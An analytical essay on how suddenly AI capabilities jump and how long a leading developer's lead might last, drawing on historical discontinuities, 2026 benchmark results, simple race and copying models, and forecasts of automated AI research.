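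Nuclear weapons are the favourite example of a technology that jumped ahead of its trend, but people disagree about what made them so sudden. The post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the physics of the chain reaction was only part of the cause, because engineers also had to learn to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity. A reader objected to choosing time windows and measures until a historical jump disappears. Both points have some merit. The jump in energy per kilogram was real, but it took a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which no small group could have afforded.

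Another argument for a sudden jump, also used by Steven Byrnes, is that a small difference between the brains of chimpanzees and people produced an enormous gain in ability. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering. If it had been, it might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse than people at both. AI developers are aiming for these abilities, so they should pass through the intermediate stages. People may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to better individual brains. AI Impacts considers the evolutionary argument weak but says further research could make it compelling.

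Others expect a jump when a technology crosses a threshold of usefulness, as when a boat that improves a little each year becomes good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if people know a threshold is valuable, they will spend heavily to cross it early. If a gun is worth a hundred times more once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second, manufacturers will pay up to nearly a hundred times more to make one. Bullet speed may then jump without a jump in value for money. This argument holds only if developers know where the threshold is, and Grace notes that nuclear weapons were already worth an enormous effort by the time physicists understood that they were possible.

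The most obvious threshold for AI is human ability, since a program slightly worse than a person may be worth little and one slightly better may be worth a salary. AI Impacts points out that people differ greatly in skill, so there is no single human level to cross. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. Recent models have crossed the human range much faster on some tests.

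A more basic objection is that a smooth trend doesn't show what will happen when it reaches a certain level. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that straight lines often continue for another year or two. But it is hard to know which point on the line corresponds to an important event in the world. The historical record can't settle that, or how much AI could speed up AI research. Such a speedup might produce very fast growth without any single large step.

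### Mythos and the trend in hacking ability

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model of April 2026, as a leap in finding flaws in programs and in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

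Many people had thought the two models were equally capable. Some had seen results for an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others relied on tests where both models scored close to full marks. The difference showed up on newer, harder tests.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

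A seven-month jump is far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. However, the trend that Epoch AI extended was only about fifteen months old, and AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. At that speed, a few months' progress can matter a great deal. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin notes that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact.

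OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the old trend by July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So Mythos Preview may have marked the start of faster progress rather than an isolated jump. This would fit the historical pattern. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discoveries of the 1980s, for example, the record temperature rose by almost 6 degrees a year, up from 0.4.

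### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a harder successor to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, made up of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. A model gets full marks only if it completes every level in no more moves than a typical person needs on a first attempt.

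When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best verified score by a model was 0.51 percent. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95 percent on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent on 17 November.

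The last two scores depend on an adapted setup. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes down as it plays. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than both on that setup, at 81.2 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Even without the adapted setup, scores rose most of the way from zero to 100 percent in about six months.

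ARC Prize noticed that the leading models' play was close to all or nothing. Once a model worked out how a game behaved, it usually needed about as few moves as a person. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on 96 percent of levels. If most of the games require the same few skills, a model that acquires those skills will solve nearly all of the games at once, so a modest gain in ability can raise its score enormously.

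A broad index rises more evenly than the score on a single test because different tests jump at different times. Suppose an index is the average of 40 tests, and each goes from 0 to 100 within six months. If one test starts its climb every three months, the index rises by a steady 10 points a year for about ten years. Somebody watching only one test will see years of failure followed by sudden success. Combining tests smooths the Epoch Capabilities Index in a similar way, although it isn't a simple average.

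The broad index did speed up in 2026, but much less sharply. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, the best score would have taken almost 13 months to rise as much as it did between April and November, so by AI Impacts' formula the models finished about six months ahead of trend. Several releases from two labs contributed to the rise. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but it doesn't consider the model an AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

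Broad measures can still jump if a new method has been improving unnoticed below the record. Grace gives the example of rockets. Their altitude rose steadily until they overtook everything else, and then the overall record suddenly began to climb faster. A new kind of AI could do the same, and if its developers published nothing, outsiders would have no earlier trend to watch.

### Did leaders or outsiders make the jumps?

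Since 2025, the leading labs have made the largest jumps in the underlying AI models, and other leading labs have soon matched them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3 41 days after GPT-6 Astra appeared, and Anthropic reached 98 percent in November. The best results ARC Prize lists are 10 percent for xAI and 6 percent for DeepSeek.

Outsiders also made large gains on the test by building on models that others had trained. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 percent on the public games by itself and 95 percent with this software. The team reported its own results, on games that anyone could study beforehand. It also replayed the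 games with lower scores using a stronger setting and kept the better score. Those choices probably raised the result, but they can hardly account for most of the gain.

By December, contest entrants were doing well on ARC-AGI-3 without access to the leading labs' models. The start-up Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. Frieder's entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), used an open-weight model on one graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, with no single decisive component, which is what Hanson would expect. But Frieder started from a 176-billion-parameter model that someone else had paid to train.

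Most of the builders behind the ten historical jumps had government backing or a great deal of money. Several were nonetheless outsiders to the field whose record they broke. For example, telegraph engineers and airmen, not shipping lines, beat the fastest ships. A well-funded company with an unusual method fits that pattern better than a few people with little money do.

The best precedent for a small group jumping ahead of a trend is the superconductor discovered in 1987. Theorists had thought that no material could superconduct at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and university researchers found one that did so above 90. There had been some warning, because a year earlier other researchers had found a related material that worked at around 30 degrees, only slightly above the previous record, which showed where to look.

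For AI, the record supports planning for jumps of a few months on broad measures, and perhaps a few years on narrower ones such as chess. A jump of ten years or more on a broad measure would be unprecedented in AI, but the evidence is too limited to rule it out, because AI Impacts' sample includes only two AI trends and the recent data cover less than two years.

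## How do the number of rivals and the speed of copying set the size of a lead?

If rivals can copy an advance within months, the size of the lead depends mostly on the speed of copying and hardly at all on the number of rivals. The number of rivals matters more for who comes first. A simple race model shows both effects, though all its inputs are illustrative because nobody knows the real chance that a given project will build AGI in a given year.

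### A race without copying

Suppose *N* projects are trying to build AGI, and each succeeds at random at a constant rate of *r* a year. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance each year. The rates of independent projects add up, so somebody succeeds at a rate of *Nr*, and the average wait is one divided by that rate:

average wait for the first success = 1 ÷ (*Nr*)

After that, *N* − 1 projects are still trying. Because their chances are constant, the years they have already spent make no difference, and the average further wait is

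average wait for the second success = 1 ÷ ((*N* − 1)*r*)

This second wait is the winner's lead. With three projects at 0.1 each, the total rate is 0.3. The first success comes after 3.3 years on average, and the second 5 years later. If 30 projects share the same total, each has a rate of 0.01. The first success still comes after 3.3 years, and the second comes 1 ÷ (29 × 0.01), or about 3.4 years, later. Having ten times as many projects shortens the average lead by less than a third, and dividing the same total among even more projects could not bring it below 3.3 years.

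Robin Hanson is therefore right that more competitors finish closer together, but the effect is weak if newcomers only divide up existing effort and much stronger if they add to it. Thirty projects at a rate of 0.1 each have a total rate of 3, and the average lead falls to about four months.

### Adding copies

Now suppose that any rival can copy the winner within *c* years. The lead ends when somebody copies the winner or succeeds independently, whichever happens first. The chance that no rival has succeeded independently after *t* years is exp(−(*N* − 1)*rt*). Adding up this chance over all times from 0 to *c* gives

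average lead = (1 − exp(−(*N* − 1)*rc*)) ÷ ((*N* − 1)*r*)

Rivals needed four to seven months to match GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1. If copying takes six months, the average lead is 5.7 months with three projects and 5.6 months with 30. In nine out of ten races between three projects, no rival succeeds independently within those six months, so a copy ends the lead. If copying takes a year, the average lead with three projects nearly doubles, to 10.9 months.

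The time *c* starts when the winner succeeds, so it includes any period in which rivals don't know there is anything to copy. If the winner keeps its success secret for a year and rivals then need six months to copy it, the average lead with three projects is almost 16 months. A project with no customers could keep such a secret more easily than a lab that sells its best model.

Even rivals who are watching closely may need time to switch to a better approach. Katja Grace's online discussion of *Superintelligence* covered Bostrom's claim that a project might need months to change its approach after seeing a better one. One reader asked why a rival with access to the winner's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology wouldn't overtake the winner's, and that the code might suit only the winner's computers.

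### Changing the assumptions

The model leaves out accumulated progress, ideas that projects share, and differences in resources. Each can change the lead by years when nobody copies, but matters much less when copying takes six months.

| Race | Average lead without copying | Average lead with copying in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 equal projects, total rate 0.3 | 5 years | 5.7 months |
| 30 equal projects, total rate 0.3 | 3.4 years | 5.6 months |
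| 30 equal projects, total rate 3 | 4.1 months | 3.2 months |
| One project at 0.2 and two at 0.05 | 8 years | 5.8 months |
| 3 equal projects that each need 25 steps | 1.6 years | 5.4 months |
| 3 projects at 2 each, after a shared breakthrough | 3 months | 2.6 months |

In the basic model, a lab that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. We can include accumulated progress by requiring each project to complete 25 steps in order, each taking 0.4 years on average. A project still needs ten years on average, as in the basic model with a rate of 0.1, but good and bad luck partly cancel out over 25 steps. The projects therefore finish closer together, and the lead without copying falls from 5 years to about 1.6.

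Unequal resources lengthen the lead. If one project has two thirds of the total rate, it usually wins, and the others then take a long time to succeed by themselves.

Shared ideas can shorten a lead even when nobody copies the winner. Suppose that AGI is impossible until somebody publishes a missing idea, and that each of three projects then succeeds at a rate of 2 a year. The second success would then follow the first by three months on average.

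A total rate of 0.3 may also be too high. It implies a 50% chance of AGI within 2.3 years, whereas the median forecast on the website Metaculus in July 2026 was November 2030, a little over four years away. With three projects, halving all the rates doubles the lead without copying to ten years, but raises the lead with copying only from 5.7 months to 5.9.

Copying speed looks decisive in these results partly because the model assumes that every rival succeeds in copying after a fixed time. If the only capable rivals lack the chips, copying may take them years, and the left-hand column is the better guide.

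### The chance of an unexpected winner

With constant rates, a project's chance of finishing first equals its share of the total rate. Suppose there are three leading labs at 0.1 each and 100 small projects at 0.0003 each. The small projects have a combined rate of 0.03, so the chance that one of them wins is

0.03 ÷ (0.3 + 0.03) ≈ 9 percent.

An observer who watched only the three labs would miss the winner about one time in eleven. Also watching the most promising small project would barely help, because each small project has less than a 0.1 percent chance of winning. If there were 200 small projects, the chance that one of them wins would rise to about 17 percent. The number of projects can therefore greatly affect who wins, even when it barely changes the size of the lead.

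The calculation assumes that the leading labs fail or succeed independently, but they all rely on large language models. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that this shared approach can never produce AGI, and that none of the small projects depends on it. If the leaders never change course, a small project is certain to win in that case, and its overall chance is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.09 ≈ 27 percent.

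A shared mistake would thus triple the chance of an unexpected winner. However, at a combined rate of 0.03, the small projects would need 33 years on average, and the leaders would probably notice their mistake long before then. Suppose they switch to a workable method after five years and regain their old rates. The small projects have a 14 percent chance of succeeding during those five years, and a 9 percent chance of winning the race if nobody has. Together that makes about 22 percent, and the overall chance of a small winner is

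0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.09 ≈ 12 percent.

The risk depends heavily on how long the leaders persist with an approach that can't work. Scott Alexander expects them to need only a few months to change direction. The risk also depends on how many of the small projects try a different approach. If half of them share the leaders' mistake, the small projects' chance of success in the five years falls from 14 percent to 7.

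### When followers copy all the time

The race model treats AGI as a single event, but followers also learn from leaders along the way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this in a model of whether rival countries could agree to pause AI development. In its simplest form, the leader's capability rises by *v* points a month. The follower gains *a* points a month from its own research, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* every month:

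follower's monthly gain = *a* + *δG*

The gap grows by what the leader gains and shrinks by what the follower gains:

monthly change in the gap = *v* − *a* − *δG*

When the two sides gain equally, this change is zero, and solving for *G* gives the steady gap:

*G* = (*v* − *a*) ÷ *δ*

Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower gains 1 through its own research, and copying closes 10 percent of the gap each month. The gap settles at (2 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = 10 points, where copying brings the follower 1 more point a month and it keeps pace, five months behind. A gap that starts at 20 points shrinks because copying initially brings the follower 2 points a month, while a gap that starts at 4 points grows because copying brings only 0.4.

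Dividing the steady gap by the leader's speed gives the follower's lag in months:

lag = (1 − *a*/*v*) ÷ *δ*

The lag can never exceed 1 ÷ *δ*, or ten months in this example, however fast the leader moves. If the leader doubles its speed to 4 points a month, the steady gap triples to 30 points, but the lag rises only from 5 months to 7.5. Doubling the speed of copying instead would halve the original gap and lag.

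The limit holds only if a follower can close the same fraction of any gap. At 30 points behind, it would have to absorb 3 points a month from the leader to keep pace. If it had only enough staff or chips to absorb 2, it would gain 3 points a month in total while the leader gained 4, and it would fall further behind every month.

After the leader jumps ahead, the gap also takes time to shrink back to its steady size. If a jump widens it from the steady 10 points to 30, half of the extra 20 points remains after about seven months.

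Gan uses a more detailed version, in which research speeds up as computing power grows and models improve. In this version, copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Gan did not measure these figures but chose them to fit two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It judged that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. The result is sensitive to these judgments. In a simpler version with the same 12-month catch-up time, copying supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the follower is four months behind, but 58 percent if it is eight months behind.

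Catching a leader that has stopped takes longer than the lag suggests, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. At constant research speeds, the time needed is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*

In the 10-point example, this comes to 6.9 months, although the follower was only five months behind. According to Gan, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months, or 4.4 if it had as much computing power as the leader.

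A follower that depends on copying will struggle to overtake the leader, because once it catches up it has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own research. In Gan's example, the follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full pace when the two are equally capable. The leader could stay ahead by devoting less than 1 percent of its computing power to improving its models, instead of the usual 50 percent. Copying therefore shortens leads without making an unexpected winner much more likely, and a small project still needs at least one important idea of its own to come first.

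The equation also helps to interpret the lag of open-weight models, which is about three months in late 2026. If the gap is steady and their developers get half of their progress from copying, copying closes about a sixth of the gap each month. Nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from copying, and a higher share would imply faster copying.

### How often do people make the same discovery?

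When nobody can copy a discovery, the lead lasts until somebody else makes it. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time, and concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its ingredients exist. In one example (quoted in Kelly, 2010), at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. Since railways and electric motors already existed, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Some leads were very short. Kelly mentions three discoveries in chemistry, including how to liquefy oxygen, that were each made by different people within about a month.

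The sociologist Robert Merton raised the count to more than 260 in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). But a list of coincidences can't show how common they are, and according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same idea. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. *N* in the race model is therefore unknown even for most finished races. Merton also warned that if fewer people work on a problem, its solution within a given period may no longer be inevitable.

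Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several later attempts to measure the rate and concludes that two or more groups independently make about 2 to 3 percent of the discoveries in scientific papers at the same time. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else will make it in the next 20 years. Duplicates are even rarer among patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which is about 0.02 percent of the patents of that period.

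Important discoveries attract more people. In one dataset of protein structures, the most popular group drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy therefore also considers a 10 percent chance of discovery each year for important ideas, which leaves only a 12 percent chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years. At that rate, the average wait is still about ten years.

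Brian Potter found much more duplication among famous inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), which examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build it, and in 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Potter thinks that many ideas become fairly obvious once a new technology makes them possible, and that important problems attract many people who draw on the same materials and methods.

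AGI resembles Potter's inventions more than it does an average paper, because many people know it would be valuable and are trying to build it. But his percentages don't show how long the second inventor took, and some apparent duplicates were copies. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have started work on his process for hardening rubber only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. Potter tried to exclude such cases, but couldn't always identify them. Distillation lets a modern follower learn from a rival's product in much the same way.

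Some evidence also suggests that research diverges when scientific exchange stops. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, scientists cited work from the other side far less, and the topics of the two sides' papers grew steadily less alike. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed different specialities. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

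These cases suggest that effective secrecy between AI developers would lengthen *c* and might also lead them to explore different methods, which would make their chances of success more independent. A leader would then be safer from copying but more exposed to a rival with a method it had never considered. Today's labs are far from that situation, since they hire one another's staff and sell their models to the public.

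### Leads in earlier strategic races

Bostrom examined past races to build bombs and reach space. In some of them, according to Katja Grace's summary, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Soviet spies had obtained the American design, so most of that time went into work such as finding uranium and building reactors to make plutonium. The gaps were shorter in space. The first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin. Both countries had been developing large rockets for years, so the one that came second didn't have to start by copying the first.

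For AI, this suggests that a follower's existing equipment may matter as much as its access to the leader's secrets. A developer that already has tens of thousands of suitable chips is more like the United States after Sputnik than the Soviet Union in 1945. A new method that needed little computing power would be even easier to copy once others understood it. A method that needed a new kind of chip could put its inventor years ahead, even if everyone knew how it worked.

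Bostrom's examples are a biased sample, because people remember the technologies that rival states treated as contests. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison became rich from electricity, but neither he nor the United States gained lasting dominance from it, and all developed countries now have electricity. If AGI spreads the same way, a lead of a few months might bring large profits but little else.

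### Who do forecasters expect to be first?

Forecasters give the three leading labs most of the probability of developing the first AGI. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) put Alphabet, Google's parent company, first. By June 2026, the forecasts had shifted mainly toward Anthropic.

| Developer | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 34.6% | 33.1% |
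| Anthropic | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Everyone else | 26.0% | 18.9% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the three labs. In June 2026, it included 10.5 percent for groups that the question didn't list by name. The race model's similar figure of 9 percent doesn't corroborate this, because the model's inputs were invented. The 10.5 percent also covers more than small projects, since an unlisted group could be a government or a large company. Only 61 people contributed to the earlier forecast and 78 to the later one.

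In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) gave 76 percent to a for-profit company, 15 percent to a government, 5 percent to an open-source community and 4 percent to a university. Transformative AI need not be the same as AGI, and the for-profit category includes both Google and a neolab with 40 employees. Ryan Greenblatt's 3 percent for a basement team is compatible with all of these forecasts, because it covers only a very small team that wins very suddenly.

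Forecasters have little experience judging the chances of unlisted groups. One small test was Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, which named six large developers and offered "another organization" as the seventh answer. The crowd's final forecast gave OpenAI 29 percent and "another organization" 28 percent, and an unlisted organization won. This doesn't show that the crowd was wrong, because an outcome with a 28 percent chance should happen fairly often. Small teams also had a better chance in that contest than they have in a race to AGI that may require billions of dollars' worth of chips.

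## Could automated AI research make a short lead decisive?

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI makes the leader's research many times faster and rivals don't gain the same speed in time. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. At that pace, a three-month lead equals about six months of progress at the earlier rate. Researchers disagree about how much further the speed-up can go, mainly because nobody knows how far software can improve without more chips. The leader would also have to turn better software into power over its rivals before they caught up.

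### How the loop works

A lab trains a model, and copies of that model then do part of the research for the next one. They suggest changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results. If the next model is better at research, the one after it arrives sooner. A software-only singularity is the extreme version, in which this continues for a long time without additional chips.

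Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a lab has a fixed number of chips, and each time it doubles the efficiency of its software it can run twice as many AI researchers on them. Suppose also that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third less than 7. If this pattern continued, the lab would complete infinitely many doublings in four years, so it would reach some physical limit first. But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

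In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated how much AI progress would accelerate once AI could do all AI research. They gave about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would produce more than ten. Both estimates depend on their judgments about how fast research gets harder and how far software is from its limits, and nobody has measured either well.

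### What three months are worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. The leader then reaches a point where its AI makes research ten times as fast. Over the next three months it makes 30 months of progress at the earlier pace, while its rival only gets to the point where the leader's speed-up began. What happens next depends on the rival. After six months the leader is 60 months of earlier progress past that point, and the rival could be in several positions:

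| What the rival does | Rival's progress past that point | Gap in earlier progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 3 months | 57 months | 57 months |
| Gets the same tenfold speed-up three months late | 30 months | 30 months | 3 months |
| Gets only a fivefold speed-up, three months late | 15 months | 45 months | 9 months |
| Gets the tenfold speed-up three months late, then steals everything the leader knew a month ago | 50 months | 10 months | 1 month |

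A rival with the same tools stays three months behind, but those three months now contain as much progress as two and a half years did before. A rival with fewer chips may get a smaller speed-up from the same model and fall further behind. A leak can undo most of the leader's gain.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines a stricter unit than "months of earlier progress," called effective compute. It is how many times as much computing power the developers of an older model would have needed to match a newer one, using the algorithms of their own time and about three months to adapt them. The unit combines better algorithms and more chips in one number, but it doesn't measure what an advance lets anyone do.

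Even a gradual speed-up could turn a short lead into a large one. Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field, taking its length of 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project. In the model, better AI models and more chips speed up the research, so the leader needs about 15 months to make the first half of the progress and 3 to make the second. A rival on the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished.

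### Two cars on a ramp

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could give one group a decisive strategic advantage. By gradual he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead in technology during the Industrial Revolution could probably have dominated the others. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technological leads of that length are common, so an AI company might have one at the start and keep it for a few years. He thought nobody had dominated the world this way before because spies and imitators had decades to work and a whole economy to copy from. An AI company, by contrast, could keep its ideas inside one building for a few years.

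A few months later he found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else knows, which is a three-year lead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

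Kokotajlo compared the leader and its rival to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public sources, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that general progress shortens leads automatically unless the leader produces a large part of that progress itself. He guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be producing enough.

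One reader replied that spying and leaks depend on people, who won't work ten times faster just because AI research does, so a leader could build up secrets faster than others could steal them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He still thought a decisive advantage was more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid change.

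His correction matters less if the speed-up comes from a model that only its developer can use. The leading labs already have such models, as well as unpublished methods. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from an outside assessment of its research, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". So a leading lab in 2026 probably makes much more than a tenth of its own progress in secret. But its closest rivals do too, and they are automating their research at about the same time.

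### The assumptions of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company whose models take over programming and then the rest of AI research. In March 2027 the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because the company lacks the chips to test so many ideas. By September a better model has raised the pace to about fifty times what it would be without AI. By then a Chinese rival has stolen the files of an earlier model, and it stays a few months behind.

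The scenario assumes close competition and a severe shortage of chips, yet still reaches superintelligence within a year. This result depends on AI becoming much better at choosing experiments, so that a limited number of chips produces far more research progress. A two-month lead would equal more than eight years of progress at the old pace if research moved fifty times faster, but eight months if it moved four times faster.

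### Chips, harder problems and factories

The usual way to describe the chip shortage is a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by ten and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times. Progress ten times as fast would take 66 times as much labour. In the earlier example, each doubling of software efficiency took 1.5 times as much research as the last. With the number of chips fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.46, so the first doubling would take 12 months, the second 12.3 and the third 12.6. Progress would be slow and steady instead of running away, even though ideas are no harder to find than before.

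Nobody knows whether the exponents are right, or whether they would hold for AI researchers far better than any person. Labs are also adding chips quickly, which would sustain the feedback loop but make its speed depend on construction and chip supply.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak to make the software-only version likely. He describes it as a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, and produces something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo expects AI's current weaknesses, including its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over the research.

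Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that hiring and new chips used to offset this and keep progress steady. The number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help them more and more to hold progress at its new, faster pace.

Physical work is slower still. A reader of Kokotajlo's review pointed out that software turns ideas into abilities unusually easily, and that a strategic threat must eventually have an effect outside software. Suppose a leader's AI designs a new weapon that takes two years to manufacture. A rival that reaches the same design three months later and can build as quickly will finish three months after the leader. Thirty months of research progress have given the leader a three-month head start in weapons, and the rival has had two years to watch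 the leader build them. Robots could shorten construction, but they are far behind software. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

### Code written and progress made

Labs have published many figures on how much their researchers use AI, and this use has grown much faster than progress has. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, says this usage is valued at the prices customers pay. By November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. At Anthropic, the average contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

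Producing eight times as much code speeds up progress by much less than eight times. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't help with the other half. If the two halves matter equally, a researcher's output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. With the same number of chips, Greenblatt's formula then gives 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times the software progress. If half the new code is padding or does nothing useful, software progress is only about 1.5 times as fast.

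OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the same distinction. In September, the company said its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those measures. It believes it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. For a second report in November, OpenAI tracked code, experiments and model ability separately. Udinmwen (2026) describes the uneven results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs the models.

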